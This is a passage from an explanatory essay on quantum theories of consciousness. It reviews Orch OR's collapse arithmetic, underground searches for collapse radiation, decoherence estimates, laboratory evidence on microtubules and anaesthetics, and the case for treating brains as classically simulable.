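Here τ is the time until collapse, ħ is about $1.05\times10^{-34}$ joule-seconds, and G is the constant that sets the strength of gravity. The symbol δρ is the density of matter at a point in one arrangement minus the density there in the other, so $E_G$ is the gravitational energy of the *difference* between the two arrangements. More mass or a wider separation makes $E_G$ larger and the collapse faster.

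Hameroff and Penrose originally wanted a collapse every 25 milliseconds, to match a brain rhythm. That requires $E_G = 1.05\times10^{-34}/0.025$, or about $4\times10^{-33}$ joules, roughly a trillionth of the thermal energy of a molecule at body temperature.

Microtubules are built from a protein called tubulin, and each tubulin weighs about as much as 9,000 carbon nuclei. In Orch OR, every nucleus is assumed to be displaced by about its own radius, $2.5\times10^{-15}$ metres. For one carbon nucleus of mass m and radius a, $E_G$ is roughly $Gm^2/a$, or $10^{-47}$ joules, so a nucleus on its own would stay in superposition for about 300,000 years. A whole tubulin contributes about $10^{-43}$ joules, so a 25-millisecond collapse needs about $4\times10^{10}$ tubulins.

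Hameroff and Penrose's own figure is $2\times10^{10}$, according to McQueen (2023), in *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?*. A neuron contains about a billion tubulins. If a thousandth of them take part, the superposition extends over 20,000 neurons. (McQueen prints the fraction as 0.001%, but his totals require 0.1%.)

A conscious moment in Orch OR then happens in four stages:

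1. Tubulins in many neurons enter superpositions of two shapes and become entangled.
2. The superposition develops as a quantum computation, while a gel of the protein actin shields the microtubules from the rest of the cell.
3. When the superposition has lasted for about $\hbar/E_G$, it collapses, and each tubulin takes on one definite shape.
4. The collapse is a moment of experience, and the resulting shapes influence how the neurons fire.

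The newer version of the theory, with ten million collapses a second, needs coherence to last only $10^{-7}$ seconds. But a faster collapse requires a larger $E_G$, and therefore more tubulins. Ma and Wang put the number at $10^{15}$, about one in ten thousand of those in the brain. The collapses are also 250,000 times as frequent as the brain rhythm that the theory started from, which has 40 cycles a second. Hameroff and Penrose suggest that slow rhythms arise as beats between faster oscillations. For example, two oscillations at 10,000,000 and 10,000,040 cycles a second drift in and out of step 40 times a second.

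The formula is computable, as the arithmetic above shows. It gives the time of a collapse, but Penrose's argument about mathematics depends on *which* alternative results, and he has no equation for that. Diósi uses the same formula and treats the outcome as random.

### Searching for collapse underground

Diósi turned the formula into a complete theory by adding a random force that constantly jostles every particle. Charged particles emit radiation when jostled, so his theory predicts that all ordinary matter emits faint radiation.

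Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021), in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, looked for this glow with a germanium detector in the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy. The mountain above the laboratory blocks all but about one in a million cosmic rays. Over 62 days, the team counted photons with energies between 1 million and 3.8 million electronvolts.

The expected number of extra photons depends on a length, $R_0$. For a particle with no size, the formula gives an infinite $E_G$ and instant collapse, so anyone using it has to spread each particle's mass over the width $R_0$. A smaller width means more radiation. For this detector, the expected number was $1.8\times10^{-29}/R_0^3$, with $R_0$ in metres.

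Penrose had suggested using the distance over which a nucleus in the material is spread out, which leaves no number to adjust. In a germanium crystal cooled with liquid nitrogen, that distance is about $5\times10^{-12}$ metres. If the theory were right, the detector would have recorded about 144,000 extra photons. It recorded 576 in total, and the team had expected 506 from ordinary radioactivity. The team concluded that the "natural parameter-free version" of the theory is wrong.

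The result doesn't exclude larger values of $R_0$, but two later searches have raised the minimum. *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT* (2025) used a detector built to look for dark matter, and was the first to account for how radiation from electrons and protons partly cancels at low energies.

| Experiment | Material and exposure | Smallest $R_0$ still allowed (metres) |
|---|---|---|
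| Gran Sasso | Germanium, 62 days | $5.4\times10^{-11}$ |
| Majorana Demonstrator | Germanium, 37.5 kilogram-years | $8.7\times10^{-11}$ |
| XENONnT | Liquid xenon, 1.16 tonne-years | $4.5\times10^{-10}$ |

Members of the Gran Sasso team then applied their limit to Orch OR. If $R_0$ is at least $5.4\times10^{-11}$ metres, each nucleus in a tubulin is spread over a region about 20,000 times wider than the distance it moves. Its two positions therefore overlap almost completely, which reduces $E_G$ by roughly the cube of that ratio, a factor of $10^{13}$. According to McQueen, the team found that a collapse within 25 milliseconds would take $4\times10^{23}$ tubulins in $4\times10^{17}$ neurons, whereas a human brain has about $10^{11}$ neurons. Physics World's *Quantum theory of consciousness put in doubt by underground experiment* (2022) reported the team's conclusion that Orch OR is "highly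 implausible" when based on the simplest collapse theory.

Penrose replies that this isn't his theory, which involves no random force. In his account, collapse is instantaneous and acts backwards in time, so the particle turns out to have been in roughly one place all along. Nothing accelerates it suddenly, and it gives off no radiation. McQueen, who recounts this reply, adds that nobody had ever advocated the version of Orch OR that the experiment refuted.

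Curceanu and colleagues, who include Diósi and several of the Gran Sasso experimenters, agree that the radiation searches have not tested Penrose's formula. They complain that people have shortened "the parameter-free version is ruled out" to "gravity-related collapse is ruled out". News coverage at the time made a similar simplification, such as a caption in Musser (2020), *One of quantum physics' greatest paradoxes may have lost its leading explanation*, that described gravity as unlikely to be the cause of collapse.

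The reply is correct, but it works because Penrose hasn't specified how collapse proceeds. He gives a formula for how long a superposition lasts but doesn't describe the process, so experimenters have no side effects to look for. McQueen thinks it reasonable to wait for better concepts, since theories that do specify the process have had trouble with unwanted radiation and with relativity. That may be good strategy for a physicist, but it leaves little for present experiments to contradict. *Spontaneous wave function collapse from non-local gravitational self-energy* (2025) shows that a more definite theory is possible. It proposes a collapse mechanism based on gravity that predicts no radiation, and suggests testing it with atom interferometers or small mechanical devices.

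Penrose and three colleagues have also proposed a direct test, in which experimenters would put a tiny mirror into a superposition of two positions and time how long the interference lasts. Nobody has yet managed to isolate the mirror well enough from heat and vibration. If the superposition did collapse at the predicted time, physicists would have learned something important about gravity. They would still not know whether the outcomes are uncomputable, because for any finite list of outcomes there is a program that produces it.

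### How long coherence could last in a brain

A superposition in a brain can collapse in Penrose's way only if decoherence doesn't destroy it first. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, calculated how quickly decoherence would do so.

He began with a neuron that is both firing and not firing. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, so in this superposition those ions would be on both sides of the membrane at once, about 10 nanometres apart. If a water molecule bounces off one of them, the molecule's later path depends on which side the ion was on, as the stray photon's path depended on the qubit in the earlier example. One collision is enough to destroy the superposition, because the molecule's quantum wavelength, about 0.03 nanometres, is much smaller than the gap. A superposition of a single ion would last about $10^{-14}$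 seconds before a collision. With a million ions, the first collision comes a million times sooner, after about $10^{-20}$ seconds.

For microtubules, Tegmark considered a kink in the electrical polarisation that travels along the tube and carries about a thousand elementary charges. If the kink were in two places at once, its electrical pull on the nearest ion outside would destroy the superposition in about $10^{-13}$ seconds, whereas neural activity takes between $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-1}$ seconds. He added that a better-protected quantum process wouldn't help, because it would decohere as soon as it interacted with the neurons.

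Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, accepted that firing neurons are classical but objected that Orch OR doesn't involve kinks. It involves tubulins in two shapes. They changed three things in Tegmark's formula:

- The distance between the two alternatives is the size of a nucleus instead of the 24-nanometre width of a microtubule. This alone lengthens the time by a factor of about $10^7$.
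- A tubulin acts on distant ions as a dipole, with positive and negative ends, because nearby ions mostly screen its overall charge.
- Water and protein weaken electrical forces by a factor of at least 10.

The result is $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ seconds. They also argued that layers of ordered water and actin gel could protect a whole bundle of microtubules and extend the time to $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ seconds, long enough for the original 25-millisecond collapse.

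| Estimate | Superposition | Time before decoherence (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | A neuron firing and not firing | $10^{-20}$ |
| Tegmark | A kink at two places on a microtubule | $10^{-13}$ |
| Hagan and colleagues | Tubulin in two shapes | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ |
| Hagan and colleagues | A bundle shielded by gel and ordered water | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ |

They were right that Tegmark had analysed a different model, but their own estimate has a serious gap because it uses the dipole moment of one tubulin, whereas Orch OR needs $2\times10^{10}$ tubulins in a single superposition. More tubulins give the surroundings more ways to disturb the superposition. If the surroundings of each tubulin act independently, Tegmark's formula divides the superposition's lifetime by the square root of the number of tubulins, about 140,000, which leaves less than $10^{-9}$ seconds. If their effects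 add up directly, as they do for the ions in a neuron, the lifetime is about $10^{-14}$ seconds.

A separation of $2.5\times10^{-15}$ metres between two versions of a protein is about a forty-thousandth of the width of an atom, and it is hard to see how such a small difference could matter to a neuron. If the two versions also differ in a way that does matter, such as where their electric charges are, that difference can affect their surroundings too.

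Hagan and colleagues pointed out that Tegmark's formula gives shorter decoherence times at lower temperatures, which is the opposite of what experimenters see. The formula fails near absolute zero because the spread it assumes in the nearby ion's position grows without limit as the temperature falls. At body temperature the assumed spread is about 0.008 nanometres, which is reasonable, so the objection doesn't undermine the estimate for brains.

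They compared the proposed shielding to a laser, which stays coherent at room temperature because a power source keeps driving it. But a laser keeps many photons in the same state, while Orch OR needs many proteins to stay in a superposition of two different states. Nobody has measured coherence lasting for milliseconds in a microtubule, with or without gel. Rosa and Faber, in *Quantum Models of Mind*, disagreed with parts of both papers. They found Orch OR incompatible with decoherence, but thought a different quantum account of the brain might still be viable.

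Some quantum accounts of the mind don't need long-lasting coherence. The physicist Henry Stapp replied to Tegmark in a paper that borrowed his title, *The importance of quantum decoherence in brain processes* (2000). Stapp's theory assumes strong decoherence in the brain, and he says it relies on different quantum effects from those used in quantum computers. Tegmark's numbers are therefore evidence against quantum computation in the brain, and against Orch OR, but not against every role for quantum physics.

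The latest addition to the dispute concerns the memory of the surroundings. Tegmark treated each disturbance as independent of the one before. Dewan (2026), in *Finite-Memory Extension of Tegmark's Decoherence Bound in Biological Media*, lets disturbances stay correlated for a time $\tau_c$. Coherence is then lost more slowly at first, and lasts for about

$$\tau_{\text{dec}} = \sqrt{\tau_T\,\tau_c}$$

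where $\tau_T$ is Tegmark's estimate. (The formula applies when $\tau_c$ is longer than $\tau_T$.) In the fluid of a neuron, $\tau_c$ is at most about $10^{-13}$ seconds, so coherence lasts for about $10^{-17}$ seconds and neurons remain classical. Dewan argues that the surroundings of microtubules may have a memory several powers of ten longer than that of water, so Tegmark's figure isn't an upper limit there.

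That is true, but the square root makes memory an expensive way to gain time. Starting from Tegmark's $10^{-13}$ seconds, the memory needed is:

| Coherence wanted in a microtubule | Memory required |
|---|---|
| $10^{-11}$ seconds | $10^{-9}$ seconds |
| $10^{-7}$ seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| 1 millisecond | About 4 months |
| 25 milliseconds | About 200 years |

Dewan doesn't claim to have shown that coherence does anything in a brain, only that Tegmark's assumption can't exclude it.

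Kopel (2026), in *The quantum lifetime of a future-referential feedback loop*, notes that estimates of quantum lifetimes in microtubules span twelve powers of ten because each depends on disputed assumptions about molecular-scale behaviour. Kopel, who takes no position on brains, suggests counting how many interactions with its surroundings a system can survive before it loses the ability to carry entanglement. A complete proposal would have to state the interaction, the part of the surroundings involved, the strength of each encounter and the number of encounters per second. In one simple model, where each encounter has a strength of one in a thousand and the surroundings are as disordered as possible, entanglement survives 1,762 encounters. If they came every $10^{-13}$ seconds, it would last less than a billionth of a second.

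### What a laboratory result can support

Calculations like these can't rule out a mechanism nobody has thought of, so experiments matter more. An experiment on brains or brain proteins might support any of five claims:

1. A quantum effect exists in the tissue, beyond the quantum physics that all chemistry depends on.
2. The effect changes what neurons do.
3. The effect performs computation.
4. The process is uncomputable.
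5. The process produces experience.

The numbered argument about mathematics needs the first, second and fourth claims, while Orch OR needs all five. Evidence for an earlier claim doesn't establish a later one.

The first claim is plausible, because quantum effects occur in warm, wet living things. Gassab, Adams and colleagues regard enzymes as the best-established case in *Quantum in Biology, Quantum for Biology, and Biology for Quantum* (2026). Some enzymes move a hydrogen nucleus from one molecule to another, and the nucleus can *tunnel* through an energy barrier that classical physics would require it to climb. Replacing hydrogen with deuterium, a heavier form, slows these reactions in ways that a single classical barrier often can't explain. The researchers also consider it reasonable, though less certain, that birds sense magnetic fields through pairs of electron spins. These examples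 involve a few particles for a short time, while Orch OR needs billions of proteins.

#### Light in microtubules

Tubulin contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light. Babcock and colleagues (2024) studied how many tryptophans can share the energy of one photon. If the tryptophans stay in step, the waves they emit reinforce one another and the energy comes out faster than from a single molecule, an effect called *superradiance*. Their calculations for large microtubule networks, with tens of thousands of tryptophans, showed strongly superradiant states. In their experiments, tubulin assembled into microtubules re-emitted a larger share of the light it absorbed than unassembled tubulin did, as they expected.

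Kalra and colleagues (2023) found that the absorbed energy moved about 6.6 nanometres through microtubules before it was lost, slightly less than the 8-nanometre length of one tubulin. Adding the anaesthetics etomidate or isoflurane reduced the distance by about 14%, to about 5.7 nanometres. Orch OR predicts that anaesthetics disturb quantum processes in microtubules, so its defenders value this result highly.

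Ma and Wang think the 6.6 nanometres are hard to explain by simple classical hopping from one molecule to the next. Gassab and colleagues are more cautious in their review, noting that a more structured form of classical hopping may reproduce some of these long-range patterns, and that energy can drain away by competing routes. An anaesthetic might simply open another such route. Ma and Wang add that if the theory is right, the effect should be largest for the most potent anaesthetics, and so far this pattern has appeared only in computer models.

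Both experiments used prepared protein and external ultraviolet light. Living cells glow very faintly as a by-product of their metabolism, but nobody has shown that neurons use this light. The energy persists for about $10^{-8}$ seconds, which Ma and Wang treat as evidence about how long coherence lasts. But an excitation can persist without staying coherent, because energy that hops classically also takes time to disappear. The excitation also rearranges electrons but barely moves the nuclei, so it isn't the superposition of displaced mass that Penrose's formula requires.

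These results are some evidence of a quantum effect in isolated protein, but not in living brain tissue. They don't show that the effect changes what neurons do.

#### Rats, mice and anaesthetics

Khan and colleagues (2024) tested the link between microtubules and anaesthesia in rats. They gave rats epothilone B, a drug that stabilises microtubules, and then the anaesthetic isoflurane. They timed how long each rat took to lose its *righting reflex*, the ability to roll back onto its feet. Rats given epothilone B took 69 seconds longer on average.

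The effect doesn't seem to be due to chance. Ma and Wang report that a 2025 study broadly replicated it in mice with other drugs that act on microtubules. An earlier study of people having breast cancer surgery found that previous treatment with taxanes, chemotherapy drugs that also stabilise microtubules, was associated with a change in sensitivity to inhaled anaesthetics.

Defenders of Orch OR deserve some credit for predicting the result in rats. But microtubules also carry receptors and other materials to the places where neurons communicate, and a drug that changes this transport could change the response to an anaesthetic without any quantum effect. Khan and colleagues didn't measure a quantum process. Their result is evidence that microtubules matter to anaesthesia, which a classical neuroscientist can accept, but by itself it supports none of the five claims.

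Ma and Wang describe reports from a group led by Anirban Bandyopadhyay that microtubules resonate at frequencies from thousands to trillions of cycles a second, and that cultured neurons fired differently when the researchers manipulated these resonances. If other laboratories confirm this, it would show that vibrations in microtubules affect neural function, but not that the vibrations are quantum, since classical objects such as guitar strings also resonate.

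An experiment could connect these findings by recording microtubule signals and brain activity together in a living animal as it loses consciousness. It would have to show that a signal with no classical explanation fades as the animal becomes unconscious, and that drugs that protect the signal also protect consciousness.

#### Nuclear spins

The physicist Matthew Fisher has proposed a different location for quantum processing in the brain, the nuclei of phosphorus atoms. Each nucleus has a spin, which acts like a tiny magnet and interacts only weakly with its surroundings. Fisher suggested that clusters of calcium and phosphate, called Posner molecules, could protect entangled spins for as long as $10^5$ seconds, more than a day. If two entangled clusters entered different neurons, they might cause both neurons to release their chemical signals together. Later calculations found much shorter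 times for realistic clusters, and nobody has observed entangled spins in a Posner molecule.

This theory has the advantage that researchers can test it with isotopes, which are nearly identical in their chemistry but can differ in spin. The results are mixed:

- In mice, xenon isotopes with nuclear spin were weaker anaesthetics than isotopes without it.
- In rats, two isotopes of lithium had different effects on behaviour.
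- In mice whose calcium levels researchers had lowered to deepen anaesthesia, calcium-43, which has spin, and calcium-40, which doesn't, reversed the effect equally well.

The calcium result counts against Fisher's mechanism. The xenon result is probably the best candidate for a quantum effect that changes what a brain does, and so for the second claim. But Ma and Wang note that the effect might come from pairs of electron spins, without Posner molecules, or from conventional differences in how the isotopes reach and bind to their targets. Even if spin affects anaesthesia, a chemical reaction whose speed depends on spin isn't a computation.

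#### The disputed brain scans

Kerskens and López Pérez (2022) claimed to have found signs of entanglement in living human brains. They borrowed an idea from proposed tests of quantum gravity. If an unknown system can entangle two known quantum systems, the unknown system can't be purely classical. The known systems were the spins of hydrogen nuclei, which MRI scanners measure, and the unknown one was some process in the brain.

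"Experimental indications of non-classical brain functions" (Kerskens and López Pérez, 2022) describes a scan that suppresses the ordinary MRI signal. In people who were awake, the remaining signal showed small bursts in time with the heartbeat. The bursts weakened with loss of consciousness, and related measures correlated with scores on memory tasks. The paper suggests that the brain might use quantum computation.

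A published critique argued that the heartbeat could explain the bursts. Each beat moves the brain slightly and pushes blood and fluid through it, and MRI is very sensitive to movement. Long-range magnetic interactions between nuclei can produce similar signals classically, and small changes to the scanning sequence can create or remove these signals. Kerskens and López Pérez replied that they had controlled for these effects, and called for tests at several centres. No independent group has published a replication.

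If the signal comes from entanglement, it would support the claim that a quantum effect exists in the brain. Its link with wakefulness wouldn't show that the effect does anything, since heartbeat and blood flow also change when people fall asleep. Researchers could run the same scan on an inanimate object with artificial pulsation. If the bursts appeared there too, they wouldn't be a sign of consciousness.

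#### The 2026 reviews

Ma and Wang assessed the three main research programmes, which focus on microtubules, nuclear spins and brain scans. They asked whether each mechanism could work in warm tissue, whether it explains experience, and whether experiments could distinguish it from classical alternatives. They concluded that "no quantum approach to consciousness presently satisfies all requirements convincingly". They viewed the microtubule programme most favourably, citing emerging support and concrete experiments, and asked for independent replications with the analysis fixed in advance.

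The review by Gassab and colleagues covers quantum effects throughout biology and sets a stricter test by requiring that the quantum description be *necessary* to explain what living things do. It calls microtubules "an interesting but unresolved photophysical candidate". The broader idea, that microtubules support quantum computation on the scale of thought, is speculative and controversial according to the review, which does not treat it as evidence about how light behaves in them. Neither review reports an experiment that tests whether any process in the brain is uncomputable.

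## The case for treating brains as ordinary physical computers unless shown otherwise

Experiments on brains have so far found no process that a classical computer couldn't simulate, although they can't rule one out. The *default view* is the working assumption that brains are ordinary physical systems whose behaviour a classical computer could in principle simulate. Its supporters can argue, without claiming proof, that the evidence makes it the sensible place to start and that anyone who rejects it should have a specific reason.

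### What the default view claims

Suppose we had a full description of a brain at one moment and of every signal that reached it afterwards. According to the default view, some program with as much time and memory as it needs could use this to produce speech, movements and patterns of neural firing with probabilities as close as we like to those of the real brain. If chance affects what the person does next, the program has to get the probabilities right but doesn't have to predict the outcome.

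A textbook model of a neuron shows what such a program does. The neuron's voltage starts at −65 millivolts, a steady input pushes it towards −45, and the neuron fires when the voltage reaches −50. The voltage closes the remaining gap to −45 at a rate of one-twentieth per millisecond. A program that updates the voltage once a millisecond gives a firing time of 28 milliseconds. A program with steps of a tenth of a millisecond gives the exact answer, 27.7. Real neurons have thousands of inputs and many kinds of ion channel, the pores that let charged atoms through the membrane. Simulating them takes much more of the same kind of computation.

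The voltage in this example varies smoothly, so the default view doesn't imply that brains are digital. It also doesn't imply that they resemble today's computers. Most computers keep memory separate from the processor, whereas the connections between neurons both store what we learn and help us use it.

Saying that the brain is a computer is a stronger claim than saying that a computer could simulate it, and philosophers disagree about what the stronger claim means. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (2002) argued that nobody could discover that the brain is a computer, because somebody has to decide which physical states count as 0s and 1s. He wrote that, with enough freedom in that decision, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of moving molecules in the wall matches the program's steps.

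The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simpler example. A rock in the morning sun warms one degree at a time. If we label its successive temperatures 0, 1, 0 and 1, the rock seems to flip a bit repeatedly. But a real bit-flipper always turns a 0 into a 1, whereas a rock at the same temperature in the evening gets colder. A stricter definition of computation, which requires the right response in every case, excludes the rock. Neurons might well satisfy a strict definition, but the default view doesn't depend on that, because a computer can simulate things that don't compute, such as planets.

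The default view also leaves open whether running a program could produce experience, so it is compatible with position B on Penrose's list.

### Known physics and noisy neurons

The main reason to treat brains as ordinary physical computers by default is that known physics appears to be computable, and brains are made of the same kinds of atoms as everything else. Scientists routinely calculate how currents flow, chemicals diffuse and small quantum systems change. In *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, Wolpert (2024) uses the physical Church–Turing thesis to connect computer science with physics as he examines the idea that our universe is a simulation.

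The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary machine that can do more than an ordinary Turing machine. This *accelerating* Turing machine completes each step in half the time of the one before, so if the first step takes one second, infinitely many steps take only two (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2). To find out whether a program ever stops, the machine writes 0, simulates the program, and changes the 0 to 1 if the program stops. After two seconds the answer is correct. But the hundredth step would have to take about $10^{-30}$ seconds, which is far less time than any process in a neuron takes.

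Another imaginary machine can store any real number in a single square of its tape, including one that encodes the halting function, as the gate angle did in the earlier example. A physical quantity could hold such a number only if it were infinitely precise. A neuron's voltage varies over about 100 millivolts. If random fluctuations blur it by a tenth of a millivolt, it has about a thousand distinguishable levels, enough for about ten binary digits. Noise therefore makes it harder for known physics to produce uncomputable abilities.

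Noise also limits how much fine detail a simulation needs. Neurons communicate mostly by spikes, which are brief electrical pulses. Spikes pick up small random delays as they travel, and synapses release their chemical signals unreliably and in varying amounts. Litt and colleagues cite a 2001 review by their coauthor Chris Eliasmith, which found that recording each spike's time to within about a millisecond captures nearly all the information the spikes carry. With one-millisecond steps, the earlier example was off by only 0.3 milliseconds, which is accurate enough by this standard.

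Some animals do better, such as the barn owl, whose hearing is precise to within microseconds. Averaging over many spikes can recover finer timing, but averaging N spikes with independent errors reduces the error only by a factor of √N. If each spike is off by about a millisecond, detecting a shift of one microsecond takes about a million spikes. Detecting a shift of $10^{-13}$ seconds, Tegmark's figure for how long a superposition in a microtubule lasts, would take about $10^{20}$ spikes. If all 86 billion neurons in a human brain fired once a second, they would need about 37 years to produce that many.

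Litt and colleagues conclude that we can treat individual quantum events in the brain as noise. They are right about the timing of these events, but a very short event can still have a large effect. For example, a single radioactive decay can set off a Geiger counter. Litt and colleagues mention that opening one ion channel can sometimes push a neuron over its threshold, and they accept that quantum physics may be needed to explain why a neuron fired at one exact moment.

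If the noise in neurons is random, it is no problem for the default view, since a simulation can draw random numbers with the same odds. It would be a problem if it followed a hidden pattern that affected thought and that no program could generate. Penrose's theory of collapse requires something like this, so the noise doesn't refute it. But the noise does make the theory harder to defend, because the collapses would have to influence many neurons in a coordinated way to reliably affect what a person thinks.

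### Bird flight, transistors and the right level of explanation

Litt and colleagues compare quantum explanations of thought to explaining bird flight by the way atoms bond. The bonds in keratin, the main material in feathers, help make feathers stiff and strong. But once we know a wing's shape, stiffness and strength, the bonds add nothing to the explanation of how it keeps a bird in the air. A wing made of another material with the same properties would work too.

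Transistors depend on quantum physics but perform classical computation. Engineers design logic gates to tolerate noise, so that individual quantum events don't turn a 0 into a 1. Anyone who wants to know why a program printed a wrong answer can look at the code without considering the electrons in the hardware.

Neither example shows that brains work the same way. Engineers deliberately keep software separate from hardware details, but there is no particular reason evolution would have produced the same separation.

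The neuroscientist Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, gives an example of what can happen without such a designer. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson used a program that imitates evolution to configure computer chips for various tasks. Some of the evolved circuits depended on where their components were relative to the power supply. Others depended on the temperature of the room, and Thompson tried to remove this dependence by evolving circuits in fridges set to different temperatures. A diagram of the logic gates wouldn't have explained how these chips worked.

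Researchers can measure whether a higher-level description leaves out anything important. Seth describes a property called *informational closure*. A description of the brain in terms of whole neurons has this property if knowing about the molecules inside them doesn't improve our predictions of what the neurons do next. A description of a working digital chip in terms of bits has it by design. If 0.1 volts and 0.2 volts both count as 0, knowing the exact voltage doesn't help us predict the next bit. Seth thinks brains may lack this property partly or completely.

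If he is right, a simulation that includes only spikes and connections will miss something, and we would have to add chemistry, temperature or electric fields, which would make it run much more slowly. But computers can simulate all of these, just as they could simulate Thompson's chips, none of which was a quantum computer, by including the layout and the heat. So even if Litt and colleagues are wrong about how much detail an explanation of thought needs, that isn't a problem for the default view.

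### Who has to show what

In his 2016 reply to Penrose, Aaronson argued that anyone who thinks the brain differs from a digital computer that passes the Turing test (one that converses as convincingly as a person) has to say what the difference is. He expected most of his friends in computer science to say that computers can obviously be conscious, since people are machines governed by the laws of physics. Aaronson is less sure, because he thinks there is something about consciousness that we don't yet understand.

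Aaronson rejects some common explanations of how brains differ from computers. The brain is highly interconnected, does many things at once and learns from experience, but a digital computer can do all of that too. Someone who claims there is a difference has to identify a physical property that brains have and computers lack, or at least give a principled test for deciding which systems have it. Aaronson credits Penrose with proposing such a property but doesn't think the evidence supports it.

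Litt and colleagues apply a similar standard to the idea that the brain is a quantum computer. Any computer has to correct errors. A classical one can store a 1 as 111, and if noise changes this to 101, a majority vote restores it. A quantum computer can't do the same, because it can't copy an unknown qubit, and measuring a qubit directly destroys its superposition. Engineers instead spread one qubit's state over several entangled qubits. In the simplest scheme, they turn $a|0\rangle+b|1\rangle$ into $a|000\rangle+b|111\rangle$ and then test only whether neighbouring qubits agree. This shows which qubit has flipped, but not whether the stored value is 0 or 1.

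Litt and colleagues find it implausible that evolution produced anything so contrived in a warm, wet brain. Aaronson's warning about claims that something couldn't have evolved applies here too, and evolution has produced many contrived things. But they acknowledge nature's ingenuity and reasonably ask only that supporters of quantum computation in the brain describe the biological mechanism and explain why simpler classical ones aren't enough.

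The burden-of-proof argument is much stronger for behaviour than for experience. Every other organ that biologists have studied seems to work by computable processes, so a claim that the brain's behaviour is an exception needs support. We have no comparable record for experience. The only conscious things we know of are living animals, so the claim that a computer could have experiences also goes beyond the known cases. Aaronson asks sceptics to identify what a computer lacks, but they can fairly ask him why passing a conversation test should be enough.

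### What would overturn the default view

No record of human behaviour could prove the default view wrong. Any such record is finite, so a lookup table like the one in Aaronson's lecture could reproduce it, though a lookup table isn't a plausible account of how anyone thinks.

Suppose someone could tell us whether each of a thousand programs ever stops. We could confirm "it stops" by running the program for long enough. To confirm "it never stops", we would need a proof. If the proof used only axioms we already accept, a computer searching through all the proofs from those axioms would eventually find it too. So a computer could also have reached any answer we could check in these ways. A thousand correct answers given instantly would still be astonishing, and would give us a very good reason to examine that person's brain.

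The decisive evidence would therefore have to come from physics or biology. A table can also match any finite list of measurements, but physicists don't judge theories only by whether some table could reproduce the data. They would have good reason to accept an uncomputable law if a simple theory containing it correctly predicted many new effects, and every computable rival failed or had to add a special rule for each result.

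The following findings would count against the default view to different degrees:

| Finding | What it would show |
|---|---|
| Superpositions of small objects collapse when existing quantum mechanics predicts that they won't | Physics is incomplete, though this alone would reveal nothing about brains |
| A well-tested theory of collapse has outcomes that follow an uncomputable rule | The physical Church–Turing thesis is false |
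| Collapses of this kind occur in neurons and change what people think or do | The default view is false |
| Destroying entanglement in neurons, while leaving the chemistry unchanged, prevents an animal from doing a task | The brain probably uses quantum computation, and simulating it might be extremely slow but would still be possible |
| An animal loses an ability when researchers replace the random variation in its neurons with artificial random numbers that have the same statistics | The variation isn't just noise, and its source needs explaining |
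| Simulations of a small nervous system keep failing in the same way, however much known physics they include | Something is missing from the known physics or from our account of the animal |

The last test could start with the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. A failure would be hard to interpret at first because the measurements might be wrong or a chemical might be missing. If the same failure persisted after researchers ruled out those explanations, it would be serious evidence.

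Aaronson expects quantum mechanics to keep working until somebody detects a deviation from it, which would make him reconsider. He would also reconsider if neuroscientists found that coherent quantum effects in microtubules were what mattered and that the strengths of synapses mattered little, and he allows that they might tell us this in thirty years. In an earlier talk, *Quantum information and the Brain* (2012), he said that some role for quantum mechanics in cognition was "not yet excluded". This is compatible with the default view, because people can keep looking for evidence against a working assumption.

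### Objections to simulation

Campero and colleagues classify objections to conscious computers by whether they concern the computer's responses, its method or its physical make-up. The default view is a claim about behaviour, so only objections about responses conflict with it.

The default view is an unproved assumption, as critics complain, and some of its supporters have made it look more secure than it is. Searle, for example, wrote that the brain can "trivially" be simulated, given Church's thesis that a computer can simulate anything we can describe precisely enough as a set of steps. But that thesis is only about following rules with pencil and paper, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it implies nothing about brains, even if science can fully explain them. No one yet knows whether a completed neuroscience will need uncomputable functions.

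The default view has to rest on evidence. Nobody has proved that livers are computable, but researchers who study them look for ordinary chemical mechanisms and have found many. This doesn't guarantee that the brain will turn out the same way, but it gives the default view better support than its denial, which so far has no confirmed example in any physical system.

Campero and colleagues also discuss Landgrebe and Smith's argument that consciousness depends on chaotic interactions between brain, body and surroundings. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow very quickly. If an error grew tenfold every second, each extra second of prediction would require one more decimal digit of precision in the starting measurements. Predicting a minute ahead would require sixty more digits, and nobody could measure a brain that precisely.

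But the difficulty is in measuring the brain that precisely, since a computer can easily handle numbers with sixty extra digits. A simulation started from a slightly wrong state will soon stop matching the brain we measured, but it can still produce a sequence of thoughts and actions that such a brain might have produced. Weather forecasters deal with chaos in a similar way, by running many simulations from slightly different starting points. Chaos therefore limits our ability to predict a person, but the default view doesn't claim that we can.

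Feferman rejected Penrose's argument but still found a computational model of the mind extremely implausible. One reason was that there are no general rules for the insight and inspiration that lead mathematicians to proofs, and he thought machines couldn't share the understanding involved. He also doubted that any single theory could explain human thought, and he called Penrose's missing science of consciousness a mirage. He expected the explanation to draw on psychology, physiology, biochemistry, physics and "computational models of all kinds".

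Feferman may well be right that no single theory will explain thought. A simulation of every molecule in a mathematician's brain could produce her next theorem without explaining how she found it. His claim that machines can't share our understanding is different, because it might mean that they can't do what mathematicians do. But he bases it on the observation that mathematicians follow no explicit method, which describes how mathematics looks to the people doing it. The neurons that produce an inspired guess could still follow computable laws.

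### Objections about experience

Searle accepted that a computer could simulate a brain in the same sense as it simulates the weather or the New York stock market, though he is often treated as an opponent of this idea. He denied that a program could *be* a mind. He imagined himself following the steps of a program for understanding Chinese without understanding a word of the language, and concluded that manipulating symbols isn't enough to give them meaning.

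When Searle credits the brain with "causal powers" that a program lacks, he is talking about meaning and experience. Aaronson complains that this only restates the problem, which is fair, since Searle doesn't identify the powers. But even if Searle is right, he has given no reason to expect a simulated brain to behave differently from a real one, and so no reason to look for uncomputable or quantum processes.

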